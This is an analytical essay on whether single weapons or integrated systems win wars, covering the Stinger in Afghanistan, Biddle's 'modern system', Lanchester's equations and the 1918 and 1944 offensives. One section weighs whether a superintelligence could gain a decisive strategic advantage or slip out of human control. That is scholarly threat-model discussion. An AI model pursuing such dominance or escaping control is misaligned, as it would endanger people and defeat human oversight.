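# Single Decisive Weapons and Integrated Military Systems: What Wins Wars, and Whether a Superintelligence Would Be Bound by It

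## What would it mean for one weapon to win a war?

Historians, political scientists and soldiers have long disagreed about how much weapons contribute to victory in war. The single-weapon claim is that possessing one technology was, or would be, enough to win almost regardless of how its owner used it. The opposing view is that integrated systems win wars, meaning the combination of doctrine, training, logistics, production, intelligence and command through which weapons take effect. On this view, a tank is of little use and easy to destroy without fuel, a trained crew and friendly infantry nearby.

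Few scholars claim that technology alone wins wars or that it hardly matters. Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816 2023* notes that writers widely cite superior arms as an important reason, and sometimes the main one, why a few European countries came to dominate the world from the 16th century. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018), Dupuy, an American soldier and historian who tried to measure combat statistically, thought innovation was crucial. But he did not believe that technology alone had decided success on the battlefield, except possibly in the case of nuclear weapons. FPRI's *War and Technology* (2009) similarly argues that technology creates possibilities without determining what follows. Part of the trouble is that people use "win" and "decisive" loosely.

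### Battles, campaigns, wars and settlements

A battle is a single engagement. A campaign is a series of linked operations that pursue one war aim. A war may contain several campaigns, and it ends when one side gives up its aims, loses the means to pursue them or accepts a bargain. The political settlement that follows may not last. Soldiers call success in a battle tactical, in a campaign operational and in a war strategic.

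It is harder to say who won a war than who won a battle. Bartholomees, a historian at the US Army War College, argues in *Theory of Victory* (2008) that observers can judge a battle by casualties, prisoners and ground taken, and will usually agree. Victory in a war is a political condition that people have to assess, so honest observers may disagree about it. His example is a conversation about the Vietnam War between the American colonel Harry Summers and a North Vietnamese officer. Summers said the United States had won all the battles. "That may be so, but it is also irrelevant," the officer replied. The United States withdrew, its ally in Saigon fell, and North Vietnam came to govern the whole country.

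Bartholomees also separates achievement, meaning how well a side carried out its strategy, from decisiveness, meaning how far the war resolved the political issue behind it. Most people now regard the First World War as a military success for the Allies in 1918 that left the underlying disputes unresolved and made some of them worse. A side that is losing militarily can also gain politically. When the 1973 Arab-Israeli War stopped, Israeli forces had isolated one of Egypt's two attacking armies and were in position to destroy it, but Egypt had crossed the Suez Canal and stood up to Israel. President Anwar Sadat could present that as a victory at home and go on to make peace. The scholar Robert Mandel draws a similar distinction between "war winning" and "peace winning", according to the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator.

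A claim that a weapon was decisive is incomplete unless the speaker specifies the level of war. A weapon can decide every battle in which it appears without resolving the political question behind the war.

### Three tests of decisiveness

If the side with a certain weapon wins a war, the claim that the weapon won it could mean one of three things, each of which requires different evidence.

In the strongest sense, a weapon wins a war if it is sufficient for victory. We can test this by imagining that its owner still has the weapon but has mediocre training, poor supply, fewer troops or a worse plan. If the owner would still win, the weapon was sufficient. The test should vary only the ordinary differences between a good army and a bad one, since every weapon needs people to build, carry and fire it. If an army had the weapon and lost to a comparable enemy, that is strong evidence against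 sufficiency. The single-weapon claim is a claim of sufficiency.

A weapon was necessary to a victory if the side would not have won without it, even with everything else in place and the next best substitute in use. This is less of a distinction than it sounds, because many things can be necessary to the same victory. An army that would have lost without its new aircraft would also have lost without fuel or food. A weapon can also be sufficient without being necessary, if it would have been enough on its own but the side was about to win by other means.

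In the remaining case, the weapon shortens the war or reduces deaths on the winning side, but the same side would have won without it. That can matter enormously to those who would have fought in the extra months, but it does not make the weapon the reason for the victory.

All three tests depend on a judgement about a war that nobody fought, so none of them can prove a claim. They do show which evidence is relevant to which claim. For instance, records of what the losing side's leaders had already decided before the weapon appeared are strong evidence about whether the weapon was necessary, but are almost no help in judging whether it was sufficient.

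### The tests applied to the Stinger missile

The Soviet Union sent troops into Afghanistan in December 1979 to prop up a communist government against the mujahideen, a loose collection of guerrilla groups. In September 1986 the guerrillas began firing the Stinger, an American heat-seeking missile that one person can fire at aircraft from the shoulder. The last Soviet soldiers left in February 1989. The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (2015) describes how quickly Americans credited the Stinger with the Soviet withdrawal. CBS News said in October 1988 that the missile was "generally credited with having won the war for the Mujahedin". Charlie Wilson, a congressman who had championed aid to the guerrillas, said in 1989 that it had made Soviet helicopters useless and forced the Russians to fight on foot, where nobody could beat the mujahideen.

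There is a real mechanism behind the claim. Westermann (1999), a study of Soviet air power in the war, describes how commanders with a rather small ground force, about 115,000 troops by early 1985, came to use aircraft as a substitute for soldiers. Helicopters carried troops, supplied outposts, hunted caravans and supported infantry under attack. A weapon that endangered helicopters therefore threatened the whole Soviet method.

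It still fails the test of sufficiency, as the years before 1986 show. The Soviet Union began the war with complete command of the air, yet by the end of 1980 it and its Afghan allies could claim to control only about a quarter of the country. In the spring of 1982 they sent 12,000 troops into the Panjshir valley, north of Kabul, supported by more than 200 aircraft and helicopter sorties. They suffered 300 to 400 casualties taking the valley floor, left after a few weeks, and found the guerrillas back in place. They tried again in late August with the same result. The Soviet army could not win even when it controlled the air, so losing part of that control cannot be what turned a winning army into a losing one. The guerrillas also relied on their ability to hide, return, draw on the population and bring in supplies from Pakistan, none of which an anti-aircraft missile could have given them.

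The claim that the Stinger was sufficient to win the war looks weaker still at the higher levels. The mujahideen wanted to overthrow the government in Kabul as well as expel the Soviet army, and that government, with Soviet money and arms, survived until 1992, three years after the Soviet withdrawal. The victorious factions then fought each other, so the Stinger did not bring a settlement either.

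The best evidence on whether the Stinger was necessary comes from Moscow. *Politburo on Afghanistan* (Chernyaev, 1986) contains notes on the Soviet leadership's discussion of the war on 13 November 1986, about seven weeks after the first Stinger attack. Mikhail Gorbachev said the goal was to end the war and withdraw within one year, or two at most. He presented this as the continuation of a line agreed in October 1985, almost a year before any guerrilla had fired a Stinger, so the date of the meeting does not show that the missile prompted the plan. Those present complained about the open border, the loss of the peasantry's support, and Soviet officials who would not let the Afghan leader govern. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, said that Soviet soldiers had set foot on every square kilometre of the country and that the enemy returned as soon as they left.

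Nobody in the notes mentions the missile, but this is weak evidence because one aide wrote the notes and visibly abridged them. The 1985 decision and the army's behaviour are stronger evidence. Westermann, relying on the British journalist Mark Urban, dates a Soviet shift to a more defensive strategy to early 1986, also before the Stinger. Kunkle (2023), in *The Cobra and the Mongoose*, likewise concludes that the missile worked well against aircraft but had little or no effect on the decision to withdraw.

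A defender of the Stinger could fairly reply that although Gorbachev wanted to leave, he might have given his generals more time had their helicopters kept flying freely. The notes don't rule this out, but it is an argument about how soon the Soviets left and how much harder the missile made their war. The evidence that it sped up the withdrawal is weak, since the withdrawal ended about three months after the latest date Gorbachev had set in November 1986, though it might have taken longer without the Stinger. The evidence that it made the war harder is better. Westermann shows that heavy machine guns and the SA-7, an older Soviet-designed missile, had already forced pilots to change how they flew and to attack from higher up, where they were less accurate. He argues that guerrillas did not need to control the air so long as they could dictate how their enemy used it. The Stinger was a better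 missile and added to this effect, and it very probably saved Afghan lives in particular battles and on particular supply routes.

The Stinger was a good weapon, but it was not sufficient to cause the Soviet withdrawal and, on the available evidence, was not necessary for it either.

### Numbers, technology and force employment

Afghanistan is a convenient case because the side with the new missile was otherwise poorer and worse armed. In most wars the winner has several advantages, and the analyst has to decide which of them led to victory. In *Military Power* (2004), the American political scientist Stephen Biddle sorted existing answers into three groups, which the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarises.

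Preponderance is superiority in numbers, whether of soldiers, weapons, population, money or economic output. Much of international relations theory measures power this way, as do military rules of thumb, such as that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength.

Explanations of victory by superior technology come in two versions. In the systemic version, a technology changes the balance between attack and defence for everyone, so the machine gun favours whoever is defending, and the tank later helps whoever is attacking. In the dyadic version, the side with better tanks, aircraft or missiles than its opponent has the edge, whether it is attacking or defending.

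Force employment is how an army uses its people and equipment in battle, meaning its doctrine and tactics. This family of explanations also includes skill, experience, morale and leadership. Staff officers and military historians rely on force employment constantly, while international relations theorists have largely ignored it. Biddle's own theory belongs to this family. It holds that armies had worked out methods for surviving modern firepower by 1918, and that these methods explain much of who wins on land.

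Biddle's complaint was that each family is plausible and that nobody had confirmed any of them empirically. An old piece of mathematics shows how easily they blur into one another. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described two forces firing at each other in the open. Let A and B be the numbers on each side, and let α and β be the rates at which one shooter on side A, or on side B, puts enemies out of action. Losses then follow

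dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA,

from which it follows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the fight. Side A wins if αA² exceeds βB² at the start. Numbers enter as a square, so doubling a force is worth as much as making each of its weapons four times as effective.

The formula uses A and B for preponderance and α and β for technology, but α depends on more than the weapon. A rifle's effect in battle also depends on whether the soldier can find a target, whether the enemy has taken cover, and whether anyone is suppressing the soldier while he aims. These are matters of force employment, and α includes their effects even though the analyst may have taken its value from a firing range. The Dupuy Institute notes that combat modellers tend to treat force employment as a constant or leave it out because they think its effects are impossible to measure, and that nobody has found empirical support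 for Lanchester's theory or the three-to-one rule.

Wars rarely help to separate the explanations, because a rich state can buy more and better weapons than its rival and pay for longer training. When such a state wins, each family of explanation predicts the victory, so more wars of the same sort would add nothing. The useful cases are those in which the explanations predict different results, such as when a larger force lost or when two armies with similar equipment fared very differently. Biddle chose his battles with this in mind. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* observes that his three historical cases would seem to favour explanations from numbers and technology, so a success for force employment there would carry more weight than it would elsewhere.

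Even in well-chosen cases, the three factors may multiply one another's effects instead of adding to them. If a new missile is very useful to a trained crew and almost useless to an untrained one, the victory can't be divided into a share for the missile and a share for the training. One can still ask what would have happened without the missile, or without the training, which is a reason to use the counterfactual tests instead of dividing up the credit.

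### The question about superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and invention. None exists, and researchers disagree about whether and when one will. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other areas, sufficient for one actor to achieve complete world domination. The definition leaves open whether that lead would come from one weapon or many advantages combined. Whether a lead is sufficient also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

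Opinion is sharply divided on whether superintelligence would confer such a lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to be able to neutralise every rival cheaply. A second camp largely agrees that AI would be that powerful but expects humans to lose control of it. A third expects AI to replace much human labour without producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for the dominance view to hold. The gain in military capability would have to be extremely rapid, since rivals could match a gradual one, and it would have to undermine nuclear deterrence, a state's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation if attacked.

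Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the limits of past wars would still apply to a state with artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with human-level ability across the board. Opponents make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time, and even a very clever attacker takes heavy losses breaking a well-prepared defence. Ruling after victory is a separate problem. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, but not for lack of military power. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, argues nearly the opposite, that an AI that exceeded human cognitive ability would disrupt strategic thought immediately and totally, and that existing military frameworks could not contain it.

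If integrated systems won the wars of the past, their disagreement is about whether the reason lies in war itself or in human limits. The reason lies in war itself to the extent that winning would still take an integrated system after perfectly coordinated agents replaced every person in the attacking force. Enemies would still adapt, ammunition would still run out, and a conquered population could still refuse to cooperate. But armies may need doctrine, drill and chains of command only because of a coordination limit, meaning that many separate people must be trained, informed, trusted and motivated before they can act together. To the extent that this is so, the reason lies in human limits.

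The answer may differ from one part of the system to another. Even if war itself requires an integrated system, that alone would not make anyone safe. A superintelligence might need logistics, production, intelligence and command as much as any general did, but be able to assemble them far faster than a human state can. The historical pattern would then hold but give the superintelligence's opponents little protection.

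## How does Biddle's modern system explain victory in land battle?

In *Military Power*, Stephen Biddle argues that a weapon's effect in land battle depends on both the army that uses it and the army that faces it. Modern firepower destroys what it can see and hit, he argues, and by 1918 armies had learned to make themselves much harder to see and hit. On his account, every weapon since then has had very different effects on armies that use those methods and armies that do not.

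Biddle started from a run of bad predictions. Europeans in 1914 expected a short war of movement and got nearly four years of trench stalemate. Before the Gulf War of 1991, according to the Ashbrook Center, even the closest forecast of American losses was wrong by a factor of two, and most were wrong by more than a factor of ten. Biddle thought that some analysts counted troops and weapons carefully but ignored how armies used them, which he called force employment, while others considered everything, including leadership and morale, but only loosely. He wanted to study force employment as rigorously as others had studied tanks and manpower.

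Biddle defines success by casualties, territory and time. A capable attacker can destroy a large defending force and take a lot of territory quickly, with few casualties of its own. A capable defender keeps its troops and its ground, slows the attack and inflicts heavy casualties. These aims can conflict, so Biddle assesses the three measures separately instead of giving each army a single score. For example, one government may bomb for months to spare its soldiers, while another may invade at once and accept heavier casualties to end the war sooner.

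### Firepower and exposure

For much of the 19th century, infantry fought in dense formations, partly because officers could control only the men who could see and hear them. By 1914 such formations faced magazine rifles, machine guns that fired hundreds of rounds a minute, and quick-firing artillery, and this firepower made mass movement in the open suicidal. Biddle holds that this growth in lethality has been the dominant technological fact of the battlefield since at least 1900. Later inventions have mostly extended the range at which exposure can be fatal.

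Exposure is the time and extent to which troops can be seen and hit by enemy fire. A simple calculation shows why it matters so much. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a gun hits one exposed man every 3 seconds, and that a company of 150 men has to get past it. If the company walks across open ground and stays in view for 150 seconds, it loses 50 men. If its men move along a ditch, wait behind a wall and come into view for only 30 seconds, it loses 10. In symbols,

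losses = r × t,

where r is the rate at which the gun hits exposed men and t is the time they spend exposed. The attackers can save lives by shortening t, or by doing something to the gunner that lowers r. Most of the methods that Biddle describes do one or the other.

An analyst who puts a value measured on a firing range into Lanchester's equations assumes that the enemy is fully exposed. Biddle warns that models built on this assumption overvalue sensors and firepower.

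### How attackers cross the ground

Armies on the Western Front found the solution through trial and error, and by 1918 they had converged on similar methods, which Biddle calls the modern system. German stormtroops, assault infantry who advanced in small groups, used the best-known version, but the Allies had changed their own attacks in similar ways. Tanks existed by then, but Biddle thinks they were still too limited to explain the change.

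The modern system starts with cover and concealment. Cover, such as a ditch or a stone wall, stops bullets and shell fragments. Concealment, such as darkness, smoke or foliage, keeps the enemy from seeing soldiers. A hedge may conceal a soldier without protecting him, and the enemy can still shell it on suspicion. Cover and concealment both shorten the time in which a gunner has a target, but they also slow troops down and make it harder to keep them in order. Covered routes seldom lead straight to the objective and often have room for only a few people at a time. A soldier lying in a ditch can also see and shoot at little.

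A tightly packed battalion can't fit into a ditch, so its soldiers have to spread out before they can use most of the cover the ground offers. Spreading out also means that one shell hits fewer of them. Trevor Dupuy's historical research, as the Dupuy Institute describes it, found that as weapons became more lethal, ground forces spread out in width and depth and their average daily loss rates in battle fell. That fits Biddle's mechanism well, although we can't tell from a long-run trend how much of the fall came from dispersion and how much from other changes in the same period. The main drawback of dispersion is that it makes soldiers harder to command. An officer can't shout orders to people scattered over several hundred metres, and frightened soldiers find it easier to stop fighting when nobody is watching. A thin line also has less fire of its own.

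Dispersed troops therefore need leaders at the lowest level who can act without orders, which Biddle calls small-unit independent manoeuvre. No general could choose routes for a hundred separate groups, so the sergeant who can see a fold in the ground decides whether to use it and when to move. Each group is less exposed because it can fit its movement to the ground in front of it. This requires long and realistic training, and rulers who tolerate junior officers making their own decisions, which some autocracies won't do.

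No route offers cover all the way, so troops cross the gaps under suppressive fire, which is meant to keep the enemy from shooting or moving, whether or not it kills anyone. One group fires at the machine gun while another dashes forward, and then they change places. In the illustration, this lowers r, the gun's rate of hitting. If suppression halved r during the 30 dangerous seconds, the careful company would lose 5 men instead of 10. But suppression uses a great deal of ammunition, and the soldiers firing are not advancing. Artillery fire must also stop before friendly infantry arrive, and if it stops too soon, the defenders get back to their guns first.

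Combined arms extends the same idea to different kinds of force. Infantry can search a wood for a hidden gun crew but carry little heavy firepower. A tank can destroy a machine-gun post and withstand rifle fire, but its crew sees poorly, and a few soldiers with antitank weapons can ambush it at close range. Artillery can suppress a wide area from far away but responds slowly to a moving target. Used together, the infantry keep ambushers away from the tank, the tank shortens the time the infantry spend under machine-gun fire, and the artillery suppresses more distant defenders while both move. This requires units with different equipment and speeds to train together and stay in contact during the fight. Otherwise, tanks can end up advancing alone, or shells can land on friendly troops.

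Biddle calls these methods a system because they depend on one another. An army that disperses without good junior leaders loses control of its troops, and an army with good junior leaders but no suppressive fire takes casualties as its troops move between cover. The methods also take time, so an attacker using them advances at a moderate pace, and a commander who wants to go much faster usually has to accept more exposure.

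### Concentration, depth and breakthrough

Surviving the approach is not enough to win an operation. The attacker also has the advantage of choosing where to attack, and the defender doesn't know where that will be. Biddle calls the use of this advantage differential concentration.

For example, suppose two armies of 100,000 face each other along a 100-kilometre front, and the defender spreads its troops evenly, 1,000 per kilometre. The attacker spreads 45,000 troops along 90 kilometres, 500 per kilometre, and sends the other 55,000 against the remaining 10 kilometres. There it has 5,500 troops per kilometre against 1,000, although the two armies are the same size, but it accepts being outnumbered two to one everywhere else.

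Concentration also packs many people and vehicles into a small area, where they are an easy target. A local advantage of more than five to one helps little if the troops die before they can use it, so concentration works only for an army that can already limit its exposure.

Defenders use the same tactical methods as attackers. They dig in, hide, scatter their positions and support one another with fire. They also have a way of coping with an attack whose location they can't predict.

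Depth means placing positions one behind another over a distance of kilometres instead of filling a single forward line. This exposes fewer defenders to the opening bombardment, which the attacker has had time to plan. The attackers must expose themselves again at each new position, and they move steadily away from their own artillery and supplies. But the front line is weak, so the attacker may overrun its garrison, and the defender must be willing to give up ground. A government may find that intolerable even if its generals think it sensible, especially in a small country.

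Reserves are troops held back from the fighting until the commander knows where they are needed. Suppose the defender in the example keeps half its army, 50,000 troops, in reserve. Only 5,000 defenders now hold the 10 kilometres under attack, so at first the odds are worse, at eleven to one. But if all the reserves arrive, 55,000 defenders face 55,000 attackers. A defender without reserves would have to pull troops out of the line elsewhere. Reserves are hard to hit while hidden but exposed when they move by road, particularly if the enemy has aircraft. The defender also has to hold out with a thinner front until they arrive.

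Defenders often use their reserves to counterattack. Attackers who have just taken a position are tired, disorganised and not yet dug in, so they are briefly more exposed than the defenders they drove out. The defender exploits this by striking quickly, but its troops must leave cover to do so. A force trained and equipped to counterattack can also look to a neighbouring country like one preparing to invade.

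The outcome then depends largely on whether the attackers get through the whole depth of the defence before enough reserves arrive. If they do, they have achieved a breakthrough. In the exploitation that follows, they move into the rear and attack headquarters, supply depots and roads, where the people are much less prepared to fight than the troops at the front. Units still holding the line then lose their orders and supplies and may stop functioning without being directly destroyed. Biddle regards breakthrough as rare but uniquely valuable, because it can win a lot of territory quickly with few casualties.

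An attacker that doubts it can win this race may choose limited aims. It takes a modest piece of ground, digs in before the counterattack, and later does the same again. Soldiers call this "bite and hold". The attackers stay within reach of their artillery and supplies but seldom gain enough ground to collapse the enemy's whole position.

### Why better weapons widen the gap

Biddle's central prediction is that better weapons widen the gap in losses between troops who use cover and troops who don't. If the defender in the first example had a gun that hit one exposed man every 1.5 seconds, twice the old rate, the company in the open would lose 100 men instead of 50, and the company that uses cover would lose 20 instead of 10. The gap between them would grow from 40 men to 80.

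The ratio between their losses is still five to one, but the difference in what they can do afterwards is larger. A company with 130 of its 150 men left can probably take the gun, while one with 50 left probably can't. Real improvements in weapons may widen the gap further than this arithmetic suggests, because many of them help mainly against visible targets. A more accurate, longer-ranged missile makes it easier to destroy a tank in the open from several kilometres away, but adds little against a tank behind a hill.

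Biddle drew several predictions from this and tested them on battles from 1918, 1944 and 1991. If only one army has mastered the modern system, its advantage should grow as weapons become more lethal, and it should often win despite having fewer or older weapons. If both armies have mastered it, the results of their battles should change little over the decades. Better weapons should help an army far more against an enemy that exposes itself than against one that doesn't. No generation of technology should favour attackers or defenders in general, since both can use these methods.

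He treats numbers in the same way. A larger army helps only if its troops survive long enough to fight, so a rich and populous state can be much weaker than its resources suggest. In an earlier study, *Defense at Low Force Levels*, Biddle, Gray and colleagues (1991) examined the belief that a defender needs a minimum number of troops per kilometre, often put at one division for every 25 to 30 kilometres, however small the attacking army is. At the time, governments expected large cuts to the forces in Europe, and Pakistan was already defending a border with India twice as long as the one that had divided Germany, with half as many troops as NATO. Biddle and colleagues derived equations from the tempo of the attack, the defender's depth and reserves, weapon technology and terrain, and tested them with Janus, a detailed combat simulation. They found that thin defences do help the attacker but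 that there is no fixed minimum. A smaller force can still hold if it changes its doctrine and the attacker's forces shrink too. Because this evidence comes from a simulation, it can't show that real armies would manage it.

If Biddle is right, the single-weapon claim will often look true in wartime. When an army with a new weapon destroys an enemy that has left its tanks in the open, observers can easily see the weapon but not the enemy's mistakes, so they may conclude that the weapon would do the same to anyone. On Biddle's theory, a weapon may be enough to destroy a badly exposed army, but its owner can't count on the same result against a skilled one. Anyone who tests a proposed weapon only against exposed targets will make the same error.

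Biddle's claim is roughly that the force employment of both sides determines how much their size and technology matter. Richard Kugler, in his review of *Military Power* (2005), instead took Biddle to give force employment as big a role as force size and technological sophistication.

### The formal model

The book's appendix presents the argument as a mathematical model of an invader and a defender. Each side's troop numbers, the width of the theatre and each side's technology are fixed before the battle. The model measures technology by the average date at which a side's major weapons entered service, weighted by how many of each weapon it has.

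The remaining variables describe force employment. The attacker chooses the assault frontage, meaning the width of the sector it attacks, and the assault velocity. On the defending side, the variables include the depth of the defence, the fraction of the forward garrison that is exposed, and the speed at which reserves move. From these quantities the model calculates casualties, territory gained and the length of the operation. If G is the ground that the attacker would gain and D is the depth of the defence, the attacker breaks through when

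G > D,

and otherwise the defender contains the attack.

Assault velocity is the distance from the starting line to the objective, divided by the time from the start of preparations to the planned arrival of the first troops. An army that shelled the enemy for six days and reached an objective 7 kilometres away on the seventh would have an assault velocity of only 1 kilometre a day. A higher velocity leaves the defender less time to bring up reserves, but it also leaves the attacker less time to suppress the defence and find covered routes. The attacker therefore gains the most ground at an intermediate velocity.

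Biddle treats battle partly as a game because each side's best choice depends on what the other does. He looks for a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. He also varies one quantity at a time, such as how new the weapons are, to see how much the outcome changes when the troops are exposed and when they aren't.

Applying Biddle's model to a real war requires estimating its inputs, as *Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* (2015) does for the five-day war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008. It sets the theatre's width at 250 kilometres and gives Georgia a technology score of 9.59 and Russia 8.18, because Georgia's weapons were newer on average, though Russia had more troops. It assumes that half the forward Georgian troops were exposed, Biddle's standard value for a defender that doesn't use the modern system, because the Georgians had no prepared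 defences when they met the Russians. One Georgian brigade covered about 150 kilometres in 18 hours, which gives a reserve speed of 200 kilometres a day. The Russians advanced about 60 kilometres on 8 August, or about 20 kilometres on 11 August, counting only a clear assault.

Either speed is far above the highest at which the model predicts a breakthrough. With these values, it predicts that the Georgians would contain the attack unless 95% of their forward troops were exposed. In fact, the Russians broke through. The study suggests that psychological shock had damaged the Georgians' morale and cohesion, factors the model leaves out. This is a real gap, but the evidence for it is a single war with estimated inputs. It was also the kind of war the study describes as hardest for the model to predict, one in which neither army uses the modern system or has an overwhelming advantage in numbers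 or weapons.

The exercise also shows how sensitive the results are to exposure. If the Russians had attacked at the speed that gained the most ground, the model would have predicted a breakthrough, but cutting Georgian exposure by only 10% would have prevented it. Slower Georgian reserves would also have prevented it, probably because a column hurrying along a road is easier to find and bomb than one that moves carefully.

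### Where the theory applies

Biddle limits his claims to mid- to high-intensity land warfare since about 1900, meaning wars in which organised armies fight over territory with heavy weapons. He does not try to explain war at sea, the bombing of civilians to force a government to surrender, war with weapons of mass destruction, or guerrilla wars such as the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

Biddle's theory also explains operations, not whole wars. The Ashbrook Center observes that many historians think the German army fought battles and operations better than its opponents in both world wars, and Germany lost both because of Allied material superiority and its own poor strategic choices. An army could therefore master every method Biddle describes and still lose the war. This doesn't contradict his theory, since he accepts that a militarily weaker state can win a war if it is more determined.

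Finally, the theory depends on the physical fact that terrain can hide and protect people. Biddle accepts that a technology able to reliably find and destroy any target in any terrain would overturn the modern system. In 2004 he saw no such technology on the way.

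## Do the battles of 1918 and 1944 and the statistics support Biddle?

Biddle tested his theory on three cases. In March 1918, Germany broke through on the Western Front with hardly any tanks, after attackers there had failed for more than three years. In July 1944, Britain attacked in Normandy with large numbers of tanks and aircraft but did not break through. The third case was the Gulf War of 1991. Biddle then turned to statistics, since a few chosen battles can't show how often a theory is right.

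In June 2005 the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published a set of essays on Biddle's book. Horowitz and Rosen (2005) called it "a major contribution to the analysis of military power" in *Evolution or Revolution?*. The American military historian Eliot Cohen raised several objections to the evidence. Biddle answered his critics in the same issue, in *Military Power: A Reply*.

### Operation Michael, March 1918

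The United States entered the war in April 1917 and began training a huge army. By that winter, Russia's collapse had freed 48 German divisions to move west, which gave Germany 191 divisions there against 178 Allied ones, according to 1914-1918-online's *German Spring Offensives 1918*. General Erich Ludendorff, who directed German operations, decided to attack the British along 80 kilometres of front before the Americans arrived in strength.

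An analyst would have expected more stalemate from either the division count or the weapons. The advantage in divisions was 7% across the whole front. The usual view credits the tank with restoring the attack, but Forces News' *Operation Michael* places the new German tanks at only one spot on the battlefield.

The odds were better where Ludendorff attacked. Military Wiki lists 72 German divisions against 26 British infantry and 3 cavalry divisions, with 23 French divisions arriving later. The German advantage was about 2.5 to 1 at the start and 1.4 to 1 after the French arrived, both below the old 3 to 1 rule of thumb for attackers.

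On 21 March 1918 about 6,600 German guns and 3,500 mortars opened fire, hitting British artillery, headquarters and telephone exchanges. Stormtroops then advanced through mist and broke the British line. In about two weeks the Germans gained some 60 kilometres at the deepest point, on a front where earlier offensives had often gained hundreds of metres. They lost 239,800 men, while the British and French lost roughly 255,000. By Biddle's three measures, Germany took a lot of territory quickly but lost almost as many men as its enemies.

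In *Military Power*, Biddle attributes the German gains to modern-system methods used against a British defence that was too shallow and had too few reserves. He considers two rival explanations, the fog and the mass of the German attack. The fog hid the attackers, but it helps explain the first morning better than the following fortnight. Mass is harder to dismiss. Armies had concentrated men and guns for their offensives from 1915 to 1917 without a comparable result, so mass was not sufficient, but it may still have been necessary.

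The strength of the British line also varied along the front. Roads to the Great War (2023) describes how the British commander, Field Marshal Haig, had 100,000 fewer men than a year earlier and had taken over extra front from the French. He kept his northern sectors dense and left the Fifth Army, in the south, with a longer line and fewer men and guns per mile. Using the same methods in the same days, the Germans had their greatest success against the Fifth Army, where the defence was thinnest. Other things differed between the sectors too, but this is good evidence that the number of defenders mattered even against a force using the modern system.

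This doesn't contradict Biddle, who expects numbers to count most for an army that can use them and found in his 1991 simulations that thin defences help the attacker. But it does mean stormtroop methods don't fully explain the German success. And because Haig chose where to be weak, part of the apparent shortage of troops came from his decision about how to use them.

Michael did not win Germany the campaign or the war. Ludendorff set no final territorial objectives, and two days into the attack he changed its direction. Paier, in *The German Offensives, 1918*, credits the early success mainly to infiltration tactics, in which assault troops slip past strongpoints, and blames the failure on broken terrain and the lack of a goal after the breakthrough. The British stopped the next German offensive, which had limited aims, partly because they were getting used to the new methods. A new tactic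 that breaks a front may therefore work only until the enemy learns to counter it. According to *Combined Arms Tactics in the Great War Based on New Technologies*, many historians regard Germany's heavy losses that spring as the decisive point of 1918.

Cohen objects that these tactics were older than 1914. His objection has some merit for the individual methods, since Biddle himself traces some of the lessons to the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War. But knowing that soldiers should spread out and take cover is different from having whole armies trained to do so while coordinating artillery, infantry and reserves. According to 1914-1918-online, the First World War made most earlier military wisdom obsolete and forced commanders to develop new methods by trial and error, a process that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

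Cohen's objection matters more if armies understood the tactics in 1914 but could not make them succeed until they had portable machine guns, enough shells and better ways of aiming artillery. New equipment would then deserve much of the credit that Biddle gives to method. Michael alone can't rule this out, because the Germans of 1918 had both the equipment and the tactics.

### Operation Goodwood, July 1944

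Six weeks after the Allied landings in Normandy, the British planned to send three armoured divisions out of a small bridgehead east of the city of Caen. *Operation Goodwood* lists 1,369 British tanks against 325 German ones. HistoryNet gives 1,200 against about 330 German tanks and assault guns. By either count the British had roughly four tanks for each German one, and they had heavy bombers to open the way.

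Under Lanchester's equations, the British advantage of 4.2 to 1 means each German tank would have had to be almost 18 times as effective as a British tank to make the sides even. The theory that tanks favour the attacker also pointed to British success.

The attack began on 18 July and stopped two days later, after advancing roughly 10 kilometres. According to History of War's *Operation Goodwood, 18-20 July 1944*, it completed the liberation of Caen and drew in German reinforcements but did not achieve the breakthrough that some had expected. By one count, the British lost 400 tanks, 253 of them knocked out, and the Germans lost 140 to 150.

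By 16 July the Germans had predicted the place and date of this attack, as Michael Reynolds shows from an intercepted signal by the commander of their air forces in the region. *The Final Battle for Normandy* describes their defences south of Caen as four belts, up to 16 kilometres deep in total. Infantry held the forward belt, with more infantry from the panzer divisions behind. Next came fortified villages with antitank guns and mortars, then positions on higher ground, and finally a reserve of heavy tanks. British intelligence had put the depth at no more than 8 kilometres, so the attackers planned to break through a defence half as deep as the real one. The Allied bombers also faced targets scattered over a very large area.

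British tanks then moved across open country ahead of their infantry, a failure of combined arms that Biddle emphasises. Clash of Steel's *Operation Goodwood* lists the lack of close infantry among the reasons the operation failed, along with the loss of surprise and the Germans' use of mutually supporting groups of all arms.

It also lists a technological reason, that the heavier German tanks outgunned the British Cromwells and American-built Shermans. Biddle rejects German tank superiority as the main explanation. The British certainly lost tanks to better German guns, but a gun could hit only what its crew could see, and the British plan sent hundreds of tanks into view. The German advantage in guns therefore depended a good deal on British exposure.

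The missing infantry makes it harder to separate methods from equipment. According to Weapons and Warfare, General "Pip" Roberts, who commanded one of the armoured divisions, admitted that his infantry brigade was left far behind, but he didn't think infantry could have followed across such open ground in three-ton lorries. Early in August a workshop removed the guns from 76 American self-propelled howitzers and turned them into armoured carriers for the next big attack. The British could not simply have chosen better tactics on 18 July, because those tactics depended partly on a vehicle they didn't yet have.

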